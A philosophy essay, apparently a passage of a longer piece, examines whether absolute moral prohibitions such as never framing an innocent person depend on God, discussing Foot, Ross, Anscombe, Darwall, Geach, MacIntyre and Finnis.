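# Whether Moral Absolutism Requires God, and What Secular Ethical Theories Offer Without It

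## What "absolute" means and what God might be needed for

Moral absolutism is the view that at least one kind of act is wrong in every circumstance, whatever the consequences of refusing to do it. Philosophers call a rule against such an act an absolute prohibition, and the usual example is the rule against killing an innocent person. Such rules have a long history in Judaism and Christianity, and some philosophers think that only a person who believes in God has good reason to keep them. Others, most famously Immanuel Kant, derive them from reason alone. Still others think that people who stop appealing to God should judge acts by their consequences, which rules out no kind of act in advance.

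Much of the dispute centers on one imaginary case. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) described a judge facing rioters who demand a culprit for a crime and threaten bloody revenge on one section of the community unless they get one. Nobody knows who committed the crime, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent person and having them executed. Foot's mob holds five hostages, but suppose instead that the riot will kill ten people.

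Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between a track where five people are working and a track where one is. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one, and most are appalled at the idea of framing the prisoner, although both actions would result in fewer deaths. Foot argued that the corruption of justice cannot fully explain this reaction, because people would still be horrified if a private individual killed the innocent person and passed the victim off as the criminal.

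Consequentialists hold that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of outcomes. Utilitarians, the most familiar consequentialists, traditionally measure that value in happiness. For them, one death against ten favours the execution, but they must also count the damage if the fraud came out and people stopped trusting the courts. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Ethics of Punishment*, thought that such additions change how much good is needed to justify the punishment, but not the principle that enough good would justify it. A government that could not catch offenders, and punished innocent people on "manufactured evidence", could appeal to the same public good that utilitarians cite for punishing the guilty. Some consequentialists judge rules by their outcomes, and acts only by whether they fit the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological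 Ethics*, they contend that this version will not permit killing the innocent for a better outcome. Even so, the rule that protects the prisoner is justified by its results.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong, or some duties binding, for reasons other than the value of outcomes. Foot's explanation of the two cases is deontological. The tram driver will injure somebody either way, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge need not injure anybody, and is weighing a duty not to injure against a generally weaker duty to bring aid. Foot observed that nobody may commit murder to get food for their starving children, even though the duty to feed them is strict. A constraint is a deontological rule against doing something even to prevent more acts of the same kind, and it need not be absolute. Threshold deontologists think that a constraint holds until the harm of keeping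 it passes some level, so the judge must refuse when ten lives are at stake but perhaps not when ten million are. Foot's argument does not show whether they or absolutists are right, and Foot wrote that "the whole matter is open to dispute" where aid to some means injury to others.

Virtue ethicists explain right action through the character traits that a good human life needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories of what people ought to do with theories of what kind of person they should be, and virtue ethicists start from the second. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" shaped much of this debate, approached the judge's case in this way. As Teichmann explains in an article on Anscombe, taking someone's property without permission is usually unjust, but it may not be if you need the owner's machine to divert a flood.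 Having an innocent person executed is always unjust. A just person habitually refuses to do what is unjust, so on this approach the judge does not begin by counting the people in the street.

### Three claims that go by one name

Reference works define "absolutism" differently. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Absolutism*, a University of Texas glossary entry, defines it as belief in a universal set of moral values and treats relativism as its opposite. *Moral absolutism is a form of deontology*, a student page from Oxford University Press, ties it to acts that are intrinsically right or wrong. The New World Encyclopedia lists three central uses. Whether a rule has exceptions, whether a moral truth is objective and whether it applies to everyone are separate questions. Giving up exceptionless rules therefore doesn't make someone a relativist, though a reader of these pages could easily conclude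 that it does.

The exceptionless rules that Anscombe had in mind forbid an act because it fits a certain description, such as "murder", whatever the consequences. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, shows why the description matters. If "murder" just means "killing that is wrong", then "never commit murder" has no exceptions only in the way that "never do what you must not do" has none. Someone who favoured hanging the prisoner could accept the rule and deny that the hanging was murder. Anscombe therefore insisted that a definition cannot settle whether murder is ever right.

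A rule can also have no exceptions without being absolute, if it is long enough to build every exception into its wording. The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne (2008), in *What Difference Does God Make to Morality?*, argues that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. For any wrong act, then, there is some true principle of the form "all promise-breaking in circumstances C, D, E, F and G is wrong". Such a principle has no exceptions, but a utilitarian can accept it if the listed circumstances include the number of lives at stake. An absolute prohibition cannot include the consequences of obeying it among its conditions. It can still be narrow. "Never execute someone you know to be innocent" is absolute, even though it does not cover executing the guilty or killing in self-defence.

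Objectivists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what any person or culture thinks of them, while relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture, a person or a framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "Polygamy is morally wrong", which on this view may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but is not simply true or false. Relativism claims more than that societies disagree about morals. An objectivist can accept that they disagree, since some of the parties may be mistaken. It is also possible to reject objectivism without being a relativist. Moral sceptics think that nobody is justified in accepting or rejecting a moral judgment, and error theorists think that moral judgments are always false.

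Universality concerns whom a moral truth binds, and a moral truth can be universal or objective without being both. Swinburne believes that God commands particular people to follow very demanding vocations. If he is right, such a person has an obligation that other people lack and that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Conversely, if every society condemned treachery, a relativist could agree that it is wrong everywhere but add that it would cease to be wrong wherever customs changed. Relativists can even accept rules without exceptions. If a society's code forbids adultery in all circumstances, the prohibition is absolute relative to that code.

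Objectivism without absolute prohibitions is the combination that matters most for the question of God. Stuchlik notes that the consequentialists Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore were both moral realists, who believed in moral facts that do not depend on opinion. For a utilitarian of their kind, the judge's question has an objectively correct answer, which could be to hang the prisoner. Stuchlik also counts the deontologists H. A. Prichard and Ross as realists. Anscombe thought the differences among all four were trivial compared with their shared rejection of absolute prohibitions.

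### Ross's outweighable duties

Ross (1877–1971) is the clearest example of a philosopher who believed that duties are objective but that any of them can give way. *The Right and the Good* (Ross 1930) lists duties of fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning a feature of an act that would make the act one's actual duty if nothing else about the situation mattered morally. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he meant "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation".

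Usually something else does matter. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and on the way come across the victims of an accident. Your promise is a reason to walk on, and their distress is a reason to stop. Your actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Here that act is stopping, because the victims' need outweighs the promise, though the promise still counts.

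This differs from consequentialism, as an example of Ross's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) shows. Suppose keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, and breaking it would produce 101 units for James, to whom you have promised nothing. If your only duty is to produce the most good, you must break the promise. Ross thought you should break it only if the difference in good were much larger. He also thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, so in general nobody may kill one person to keep another alive.

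Ross had no formula for weighing his principles against each other. In the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he held that the general principles are self-evident to a mature mind, as mathematical axioms are, and that the moral order is "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the structure of space or number. But he thought a judgment about what to do in a particular case is never more than probable opinion. John Rawls later complained that a theory with no criteria for ranking its principles is only "half a conception". Ross had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that a utilitarian who counts both knowledge and pleasure as good must weigh one against the other, and has no formula for that either.

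Ross based his view of punishing the innocent on rights. A person who takes a life forfeits most of the protection the community owed to their own life. Someone who has respected the rights of others has forfeited nothing, and the state has a distinct duty not to punish them. Yet Ross allowed that the interests of society might be so deeply involved that it would be right to punish an innocent person "that the whole nation perish not". He didn't say how many lives would have to be at stake, but ten is far short of a nation, so he would probably have told the judge to refuse in this case, without ruling out punishment in every possible riot.

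### What God might supply

If hanging the prisoner is wrong, God could be relevant to its wrongness in at least five ways. A believer may accept some and reject others.

God might make it true that the act is wrong. Divine command theorists give God this role when they say that an act is obligatory because God commands it. Morgan's *Can We Have Ethics without Religion?* gives the example of adultery, which on this theory is permissible if God does not exist or has not forbidden it. Not every theist agrees. Swinburne thinks that killing is wrong because of what killing is, except perhaps in cases such as a just war, and that rape would be wrong whether or not God existed. Plato's *Euthyphro* poses the classic challenge to the theory by asking whether divine approval or rightness comes first.

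God might also be needed to give moral truths their binding force. An act can be good without being anyone's duty. Swinburne thinks it would be good for people in one country to pay for research into a rare disease in another, but he doubts that they would have a duty to do so without God. If a perfectly good creator made everyone and sustains them, however, they owe that creator a great deal, and helping others whom God loves is part of what they owe. God's command can also create a duty where none existed, such as a duty to worship together on Sundays rather than Tuesdays. Anscombe also ties binding force to God, claiming that the moral "ought" makes no sense without a divine lawgiver.

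God might instead be needed as a source of moral knowledge. Swinburne suspects that some people are too stupid or self-deceiving to work out whether, for instance, euthanasia is always wrong, and that revelation would help them. Natural law theorists, who think that moral rules follow from human nature and goods, need revelation less. Morgan points out that in Thomas Aquinas's version, an atheist can discover the rules by reason, although God designed the human nature they follow from.

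People who know their duty may still not do it, so God might supply a motive. Swinburne says that nobody needs a commandment to see that murder is wrong, but that the commandment and the hope of heaven may both add to one's motivation not to commit it. Morgan mentions the fear of punishment as another motive.

The last role is assurance about how things turn out. A judge who refuses to hang the prisoner expects ten people to die. A judge who believes in providence, God's government of events, can think about those deaths differently, because on this view good and evil come about only as God allows and the judge is not the last defence against disaster. Such assurance differs from a motive such as the hope of heaven, which concerns the judge's own future and not the fate of the ten.

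God might be needed to make moral claims true, to make them binding, to let people know them, or to motivate people to follow them. Only the first two count as divine grounding, which means that moral facts depend on God. For example, a judge might learn from scripture that killing the innocent is wrong, and refuse to hang an innocent man out of fear of hell. The judge's knowledge and motive would both come from religion, but the hanging could still be wrong if there were no God.

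### From "no God" to relativism

People often reason that without God there are no moral absolutes, and that relativism follows. This link has some historical basis, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists the declining importance of religion among the things that made relativism seem plausible in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Morgan, who goes on to criticise divine command theory, describes its appeal in similar terms. In Morgan's account, some thinkers are frustrated with relativism and turn to religion for objective and universally binding judgments. Religion also offers them rules without exceptions. Its rule against adultery still applies when an affair hurts nobody, where the consequentialist's argument fails, and when a marriage is open, where the Kantian's may fail.

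The inference from the absence of God to relativism has two steps. The first is that without God there are no absolutes, and anyone who takes it has to say which of God's roles nothing else could fill. The second is that without absolutes, relativism is true. If "absolutes" means objective truths, this step is short, though it still requires ruling out scepticism and error theory. If it means exceptionless rules, the step needs an argument that there can be no objective truth without such rules, and therefore an argument against Sidgwick and Ross.

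The main positions on these steps are as follows.

- Anscombe argued that moral obligation needs a divine lawgiver, which leaves a choice, as an article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes it, between accepting the religious view and giving up "morally wrong" for more concrete descriptions of acts.
- Peter Geach argued that absolute prohibitions are reasonable only for people who trust in providence.
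- Divine command theorists ground obligation in God's commands, and disagree about whether those commands can have exceptions.
- Kant and some natural law theorists derive absolute prohibitions from reason without appeal to revelation.
- Some virtue ethicists hold that there are acts a just person will not do, whatever the cost.
- Sidgwick and later utilitarians argue that impartial reason leads to consequentialism.
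- Some critics of absolutism explain the sense that certain acts are unthinkable as a residue of religion or emotion.
- Threshold deontologists keep constraints but let them yield to catastrophe.
- Secular deontologists such as Ross hold that duties are objective whether or not God exists.
- Relativists accept that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a culture, a person or a framework.

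## Anscombe's argument that moral obligation needs a lawgiver

Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that the idea of moral obligation makes sense only to people who believe in a divine lawgiver. She assumed that the philosophers she was addressing had no such belief, and advised them to stop using the phrases "morally ought" and "morally wrong" if they could. The essay jumps between topics, but its main argument has six steps.

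1. Aristotle had no special moral "ought". In the ordinary sense of the word, you ought to oil a machine because it runs badly without oil. Aristotle could call an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no blanket term that meant "wrong".
2. The modern moral "ought" suggests a verdict on an act, like "guilty" or "not guilty". It acquired this suggestion when people began to equate "ought" with "is bound" or "is obliged", in the sense in which a law binds.
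3. People made this equation because they held a law conception of ethics, on which divine law requires whatever the virtues require. Christianity took this conception from the Torah and dominated European thought for centuries.
4. Nobody can hold a law conception of ethics without believing in God as a lawgiver.
5. Modern moral philosophers have given up that belief, and no other legislator can take God's place.
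6. Their "ought" therefore keeps the force of a verdict but has lost its sense.

Anscombe compares these philosophers to people who have abolished and forgotten criminal law but still use the word "criminal". A visitor might conclude that the word expresses a special feeling. Anscombe thinks the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was in the visitor's position when he found that no statement of fact implies a moral "ought".

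Anscombe holds that some evaluations, such as "unjust", can follow from the facts even if "morally wrong" cannot. If you order potatoes and the grocer delivers them, then in normal circumstances you owe the grocer money. Someone who dodges such debts is a bilker, and bilking is a kind of injustice.

It is unclear whether Anscombe thinks a concept has survived or only a word. She describes the survival of a concept outside the framework that made it intelligible, but also writes that "ought" no longer signifies a real concept. If only the word survived, modern speakers may mean something new by it. Conant (2025), in *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility*, grants that accusing people of using a particular concept where it makes no sense is somewhat self-undermining, but denies that this refutes Anscombe. Even without claiming that a concept survived, she can complain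 that modern moralists talk as if someone had delivered a verdict but cannot say who delivered it.

### Other possible legislators

Anscombe considers several replacements for God as lawgiver. A society's norms might serve as laws, but they can be vile. She calls Kant's idea of legislating for oneself absurd, because a legislator needs superior power over those who must obey. She compares it to calling each decision a person makes a majority vote, which always passes 1–0. She accepts that people can make rules for themselves and follow them until they know better, and she finds something hopeful in the humility of this, but she doesn't consider it legislation.

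Anscombe also doubts that nature can supply moral obligations, since someone who took its laws as a guide might conclude that the strong should eat the weak. She objects to deriving obligations from a contract because nobody can enter one without knowing it. Even if using language somehow counted as agreement, she suspects the terms would be formal, such as treating like cases alike, and wouldn't prohibit murder. Finally, she accepts that the virtues might be a norm for human beings, as a full set of teeth is. But such a norm is no longer a law, and anyone who adopts it has returned to an Aristotelian view of ethics.

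Stern (2014), in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*, notes that Anscombe rejects self-legislation and contract because they do not make sense as sources of law, but rejects society and nature because their laws might be bad. The second objection is weaker, because a wicked legislature still makes laws. According to Njoroge (2018), in *Objection Sustained*, Anscombe's challenge succeeds only if obligation needs a lawgiver and human beings, individually or collectively, do not fully suffice. Anscombe's quick survey does not settle whether human beings could suffice collectively.

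### Consequentialism and killing the innocent

Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in the same essay, to mark a change she saw in English moral philosophy between John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore. Mill assumed that people need not calculate the consequences of a particular murder or theft. Moore and later writers held that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences. She blames Sidgwick for this change, because he thought people are as responsible for the effects they foresee as for those they intend.

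Anscombe's example is a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end the support. On Sidgwick's view, he is as responsible for ending it as if he had done so on purpose, so he has to weigh that against the disgraceful act. Anscombe thinks that once he starts weighing, only the expected consequences will count. She holds instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not for those of their good actions. On this principle, a judge who refuses to frame the prisoner is not responsible for the ten people the rioters kill.

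Anscombe's term "consequentialism" covered more philosophers than it does today. She applied it even to Ross, who is now usually defined as a deontologist, because he did not rule out condemning an innocent person in the national interest.

Anscombe complains that no well-known English moralist since Sidgwick could hold both that killing the innocent is never right as a means to an end and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. She says she needs both claims because of her Oxford contemporary R. M. Hare, who would let someone adopt "never kill the innocent" as a supreme principle but could not say that a person with a different principle was in error. She therefore treated an absolute prohibition and objectivism as separate demands. In her view, the "Hebrew-Christian ethic" met both. It forbade treachery, idolatry, adultery and killing the innocent, among other things, whatever the consequences.

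Her history is doubtful here. Pigden, in *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, points out that Francis Hutcheson used the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" in 1725 and thought that people should sometimes break useful general rules. Hutcheson was apparently a sincere Christian. His example shows that a philosopher could abandon absolute prohibitions without first abandoning God, though it does not show that consequentialism fits traditional Christian teaching.

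When Anscombe first read the paper aloud, someone proposed a case in which a government must execute an innocent man to prevent a hydrogen bomb war. She doubted that people who made such a threat would keep the peace afterwards. She also objected to the assumption that the government had only two options, because it might pretend to comply and arrange the victim's escape. A philosopher can stipulate that no such alternative exists. Anscombe offers no further argument to anyone who still thinks in advance that the execution might be an option, and writes that such a person "shows a corrupt mind".

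### Giving up "morally wrong" or returning to divine law

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from Anscombe's essay, but she explicitly advises replacing "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "untruthful" or "unjust". Philosophers could then argue about whether an act was just, and sometimes the answer would be obvious. Alvarez and Ridley, in *The Concept of Moral Obligation*, trace this scepticism about moral obligation back to Nietzsche and regret that defenders of the concept have rarely taken Anscombe's version seriously.

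Other readers keep obligation and infer that there is a lawgiver. In *God and Moral Obligation*, reviewed in First Things' *Divine Authority*, the philosopher C. Stephen Evans develops Anscombe's intuition into an argument that God best explains why people have moral obligations. Evans and a sceptic can agree that obligation requires a lawgiver but disagree about whether it is more certain that obligations exist or that God does not. Anscombe does not argue for God's existence in the essay, and she cites Aristotle to show that ethics is possible without the law conception.

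Neither conclusion is relativist. Anscombe thinks punishing someone known to be innocent is unjust as a matter of fact, and that anyone who disputes this is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means.

Anscombe admits that people can still ask, using the ordinary "ought", whether they might ever need to commit an injustice. Plato and Aristotle would answer that human beings need the virtues in order to flourish. Anscombe sees a huge gap in this answer, because it is hard to believe that someone hungry, friendless and in pain is flourishing. Believers in divine law can say that God forbids injustice and that disobeying God cannot do anyone good. They can leave it to God to determine how this is so.

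Pigden thinks a secular version cannot replace moral obligation. If your lawnmower needs oil, you ought to oil it only if you want to use it. Similarly, facts about justice give reasons only to people who want to be just, and many unjust people prosper. If he is right, someone who follows Anscombe's advice can tell the judge that the execution is unjust, but has little to say if the judge replies that the town needs an injustice.

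### Whether the moral "ought" came from Christianity

Pigden mainly disputes the history in steps 1 to 3. If "ought" once got its force from God's commands, then Christians who used the word should have meant, at least in part, that God commanded something, but many didn't. Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke, John Balguy and Richard Price, all British clergymen of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, distinguished what is right from what God commands. They thought people should obey God because it was already right to do so. Anscombe's account implies that these writers misunderstood one of the most common words in their language, yet their Christian readers accepted their work. Thomas Hobbes came closer to her account of divine authority, and Oxford University ordered his books to be burned.

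Anscombe could reply that "ought" had become detached from divine law by then. Pigden answers that if the word was useful to Christians without referring to God's commands, it may also make sense to non-Christians. Anscombe claims that Protestants had substantially given up belief in divine law at the Reformation, because they thought God had given the law to show that people could not obey it. Her evidence is a decree of the Council of Trent, which condemned Protestant teaching. Pigden compares this to judging Catholicism by the speeches of Ian Paisley, the fiercely anti-Catholic Northern Irish preacher. He also cites Price, who in 1758 wrote at length on the duty to obey God.

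The ancient evidence is less clear. Pigden suggests that Aristotle sometimes used "unjust" to mean roughly "wrong", and that he may not have been typical of the Greeks. Pigden's main example is Cicero's *On Duties*, written in Rome before Christianity. Cicero discusses the duties people have simply as human beings, uses the word *turpe* for what nobody ought to do, and denies that the gods are angry with wrongdoers.

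But Cicero took many of his ideas from the Stoics, and Anscombe says they believed in divine law. She might say that Cicero inherited his notion of duty from them, as modern philosophers inherited theirs from Christianity. Pigden replies that the Stoics pursued virtue because they thought happiness consisted in it, and that their theology made little difference to their list of duties. The British clergymen are better evidence against Anscombe, because they believed in a divine lawgiver but did not use "ought" to mean what God commands.

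### Obligations that people impose on one another

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall agrees with Anscombe that moral obligation involves somebody's authority to make demands. You are accountable to someone for your moral failings, but you ought to believe what the evidence supports whether or not anyone has the authority to demand it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall argues that people have this authority over themselves and each other as members of a moral community. He also thinks that belief in divine commands, properly thought through, leads to this view.

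He starts by asking what entitles God to give orders. If God only has the power to punish, obedience is merely prudent, whereas legitimate authority needs something to make it legitimate. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that all right and wrong came from God's will, so he could not say that obeying God was right before God willed it. Philosophers call this problem Pufendorf's circle.

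In a blog post, *Reply to Daniel's Moral Argument for Theism* (2024), the atheist writer Jeffery Jay Lowder gives the example of a general who orders pilots to attack an air base. The order creates a duty only because the pilots already have a duty to obey lawful orders. Lowder quotes J. L. Mackie's conclusion that God's commands therefore cannot be the source of moral obligation in general. Anscombe had dismissed this kind of objection. In her view, asking whether we are obliged to obey the divine law is like demanding a verdict on whether to accept verdicts, because obligation exists only within a law.

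Darwall uses blame to get out of the circle. People who accept an authority as legitimate would blame themselves for disobeying it, and blaming yourself is a way of exercising authority over yourself. Darwall concludes that anyone who can do this has the standing to make moral demands. In the judge's case, even without a god, the prisoner and everyone else could demand that the judge refuse to order the execution.

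Stern accepts the link between legitimate authority and self-blame, but denies that blaming is legislating. When a sergeant orders a platoon to do twenty push-ups every morning, the soldiers gain a new reason to do them. They can all blame a soldier who stays in bed, but their blame responds to the order and does not create it. Stern adds that Darwall's account needs something to make self-blame legitimate, since self-blame might just be neurotic. The natural answer is that you did something wrong, but then the act was wrong before you blamed yourself, and its wrongness did not depend on anyone's demand.

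Stern also offers Anscombe a way out of the circle. People would be ungrateful and arrogant to ignore God's commands, given all that God has done for them. Ingratitude is a vice even without a prior obligation to be grateful, so it can explain God's authority without presupposing the obligations that authority creates. But a villain can do people favours without gaining a right to command them, so God must be good as well as generous.

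This is a reasonable defence of Anscombe, but it assumes that some things are good or bad before God commands anything. Framing the prisoner could then be unjust in a world without God, and God's command would add an obligation not to do it. Stern does not examine Darwall's own theory in detail, but he allows that Darwall could treat rightness as prior to all demands and say that human demands turn what is right into what is obligatory. The dispute would then be over whether God or human beings are better placed to make the demands, and Anscombe would have to explain why a community cannot make them.

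### Obligations without a legislator

Lowder's *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?* (2025) replies to Anscombe directly. In parts of his submitted draft quoted in the journal's published review record, he questions whether morality needs categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever they want. He suggests it might consist of hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given their aims. His 2024 post gives an example from the political theorist Larry Arnhart: if we want happiness, peace and prosperity, we ought to have laws against murder and theft.

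Anscombe could accept such statements because they use "ought" in the ordinary sense she wanted to keep, but they do not replace the moral "ought" she attacked. A judge who wants peace above all might conclude from Arnhart's principle that the prisoner should hang. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the issue is whether moral requirements apply to us regardless of our desires, which no definition of morality can settle.

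The draft also discusses Erik Wielenberg, who defends objective morality without God. Suppose Wielenberg could save a baby from torture by lifting a finger. Lowder argued that Wielenberg would feel an overwhelming demand to do so, and that his guilt if he did not would be a sanction. The reviewer doubted that guilt is a sanction. Teichmann, whom Stern quotes, makes the same point against self-legislation, arguing that people decide to impose sanctions but do not decide to feel guilty. A person can also feel guilty about something that was not wrong.

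The example is more persuasive if we leave out the sanction. It seems obvious that Wielenberg must lift the finger, and less obvious that anyone has to make a law requiring it. Ross would have said the same. Anscombe would reply that this "must" is left over from divine law, but that reply depends on the history Pigden disputes. Her argument is stronger against people who describe morality as a law or a set of demands, because they need to explain who makes the law. Darwall offers an explanation, though Stern gives reasons to doubt it.

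### Laws with exceptions

Even if obligation needs a divine lawgiver, it doesn't follow that any prohibition is absolute. Anscombe writes that the moral "ought" implies an "absolute verdict", but courts reach verdicts of guilty or not guilty under laws with many exceptions. A speed limit binds drivers even if ambulances may exceed it. God could likewise forbid judges to execute the innocent unless a whole nation would otherwise perish. God would then oblige the judge facing the riot to refuse, but the rule would have the same exception that Ross allowed.

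Anscombe had two other grounds for thinking that this prohibition has no exceptions. One was Jewish and Christian teaching. The other was her view that no consequences could make it just to punish someone known to be innocent. She expected people to accept this view whether or not they believed in God. Her husband, Peter Geach, tried to use providence to connect God more directly with rules that have no exceptions.

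## Geach's argument that absolute prohibitions need providence

Many philosophers think Plato's *Euthyphro* shows that God has no essential place in ethics. They argue that if what God commands is not right, the command gives nobody a moral reason to obey, and if it is right, it was right before God commanded it. Geach (1969), in *The Moral Law and the Law of God*, tried to refute this argument without making all moral knowledge depend on God. He thought that people can know without God that some acts are bad, but that without God they cannot reasonably hold that they must never do evil that good may come.

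He took this principle to mean that some kinds of act are so bad that nobody may do them to secure any good or avoid any evil. It concerns what people do rather than what happens to them. Losing an arm is bad for any living thing, but a surgeon who amputates one need not be doing anything bad. Two people who agree that adultery is bad can still disagree about the principle, if one never considers committing it and the other treats its badness as an objection that circumstances may outweigh. Ross took the second view of punishing the innocent. Geach remarked that Ross, in writing "that the whole nation perish not", had presumably forgotten that in scripture the high priest Caiaphas says this about the execution of Jesus.

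### How far reason goes without God

Geach's example of moral knowledge is that lying is bad. Sane and honest people may think they sometimes need to lie, but they still think lying is an evil. Nobody could learn this from revelation, because a revelation from a god who had no objection to lying would be worthless. People can use this knowledge to test revelations. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes rejected the traditional gods because they lied and cheated in the stories told about them.

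Knowing that an act is bad does not settle whether to do it. Geach thought the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants and cannot get by doing the act. He dismissed a solemn "You must not" as an answer people accept only because they were trained to. A totalitarian regime can train people to feel the same awe about anything. He imagined a young Nazi who keeps machine-gunning refugees until he bleeds to death instead of getting medical treatment, and asked whether this sense of duty should impress us.

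This premise is controversial, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Ross would have said that the prisoner's innocence is a reason not to hang him, whatever the judge wants. The Nazi example shows that a feeling of duty can be mistaken, but so can a belief about what one wants or needs.

Geach found a better answer in the work of Philippa Foot, who argued at the time that nobody can rationally choose to lack the virtues, any more than to be blind or stupid. People who want to be brave cannot decide to be so only when it is safe, because that would not be courage. Likewise, someone who chooses to be chaste becomes a person who will not consider adultery. In ordinary cases this explains why a virtuous person does not stop to calculate.

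The explanation fails when keeping one's virtue would be disastrous for other people. Hanging the prisoner might permanently damage the judge's character, but an objector could ask why that matters more than ten lives. Geach imagined the objector asking "Are you the only person to be considered?" and thought that neither Aristotle nor Foot had adequately answered. Goldstein (2016), in *L'éthique d'Anscombe exclut-elle toute prohibition absolue ?*, reports a slightly different version from the philosopher Candace Vogler, who takes Geach's point to be that people could always decide their integrity is not worth dying for. The original objection is harder to answer, because the objector is not asking the judge to be selfish.

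Geach's later lectures do not close this gap. *Grammar and Function* (Nieswandt 2018) quotes his comparison of virtues to bees' stings. People need courage and justice, but an individual may die by being brave or just. So even if human beings in general need justice, it does not follow that this judge, or the ten people in the street, will be better off if the judge is just today.

### How God's law is supposed to help

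Geach thought that if God exists, it is reasonable to expect God to govern people by commands. It is less obvious that God would forbid whole classes of action. Human legislators write general laws because they cannot foresee every case, but God can. Geach replied that general prohibitions suit the limits of the people who have to obey them. People are biased in their own favour, often wrong about present circumstances and even worse at predicting the future. Most also receive no divine guidance about particular cases.

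However, people can see by reason that lying, infanticide and adultery are generally undesirable, and that people usually do better never to consider them. Geach claimed that this knowledge is itself the promulgation, or public announcement, of God's law absolutely forbidding those practices. Otherwise God would have left most people without commands on these matters, which Geach considered absurd. On this view, atheists receive the law too, just as a driver who thinks a neighbour put up a "No Parking" sign has still had notice of the city's rule.

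Geach considered it insane to ask why anyone should obey God. He compared defying God to trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows exactly what you are doing. He argued that nobody can weigh obedience against some good that disobedience would achieve, whether for oneself or for others, because good and evil come to people only in the order of God's providence. The judge therefore cannot regard the hanging as a way to rescue ten people from a disaster that God would otherwise let happen.

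Geach also used providence to deal with conflicts between prohibitions, in which somebody can avoid one forbidden act only by committing another. Secular absolutists have to exclude these conflicts in some other way. Geach accepted that they are easy to describe, but said God could ensure that people face them only through their own fault, so belief in God changes whether people should expect to face one. He found much of this reasoning in Thomas Hobbes, and something very similar in George Berkeley's sermon on passive obedience.

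### MacIntyre on Ivan Karamazov, and Finnis on human providence

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan Karamazov claims that everything is permissible if God does not exist. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took this to be a claim about what atheists might find reason to do, not a claim that they have no morals. In a passage quoted in McPherson's *Moral Absolutes and Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism*, he says that atheists can never be sure, of any type of action, that they could not find good reason to do it, because it might one day seem overwhelmingly in the general interest. On this reading, Dostoevsky was predicting the bombings of Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which MacIntyre called "the crimes of the apparently good", rather than Auschwitz or the Gulag. A blog post by Trojan Tub Entertainment (2011) reports a lecture in which he again gave Dresden as an example,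 along with the killing of civilians in Iraq since 2003.

The bombings fit Geach's account well, because their defenders usually claim that they saved lives by shortening the war. They are poor evidence that atheism leads to such acts, since Harry Truman, who approved the use of the atomic bombs, was a Baptist. But MacIntyre's claim doesn't depend on who commits such acts, because he thought only a theist could rationally prohibit them unconditionally. Defending this claim would require answering Kant and others who derive such prohibitions from reason. A theist's certainty about a prohibition can also be no greater than their confidence that God exists and has forbidden the act.

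MacIntyre, like Geach, explains why theists are bound by appealing to what people want. He says that, because of their nature, people cannot achieve their end without respecting the law of a God to whom they are accountable. This gives the judge a reason to refuse but doesn't address the ten, whereas Geach at least tries to address them by appealing to God's control over events.

Moreland (2012), in *Response to Candace Vogler*, quotes a 1997 lecture in which the legal philosopher John Finnis describes consequentialism as an attempt, conscious or not, "to replace divine with human providence". Somebody who believes that God governs the world can concentrate on acting justly and leave the overall outcome to God, but if nobody governs it, people may feel that they have to govern it themselves. Finnis also argued in the lecture that consequentialism is incompatible with belief in providence.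 If God permits evil only to draw greater good from it, whatever people do will turn out for the best, so a consequentialist who believed this could do anything.

Finnis's remark may explain why consequentialism appeals to people who have lost their faith, but it does not show that they are wrong to adopt it. As Moreland points out, Finnis thinks people can understand and apply natural law without asking whether God exists, although God may further explain it. He did not conclude that absolute prohibitions are unintelligible without God. But according to Goldstein, Vogler thinks Finnis's theory tacitly relies on providence, which gives people the assurance they need to respect absolute prohibitions when refusing to do wrong seems likely to be catastrophic.

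### From "generally undesirable" to "never"

Providence gives the judge a reason not to disobey God, but it cannot establish that hanging the prisoner would be disobedience. If God's law contained the exception that Ross allowed, a judge who relied on it would not be disobeying God. Geach's case for prohibitions without exceptions therefore depends on his claim about promulgation.

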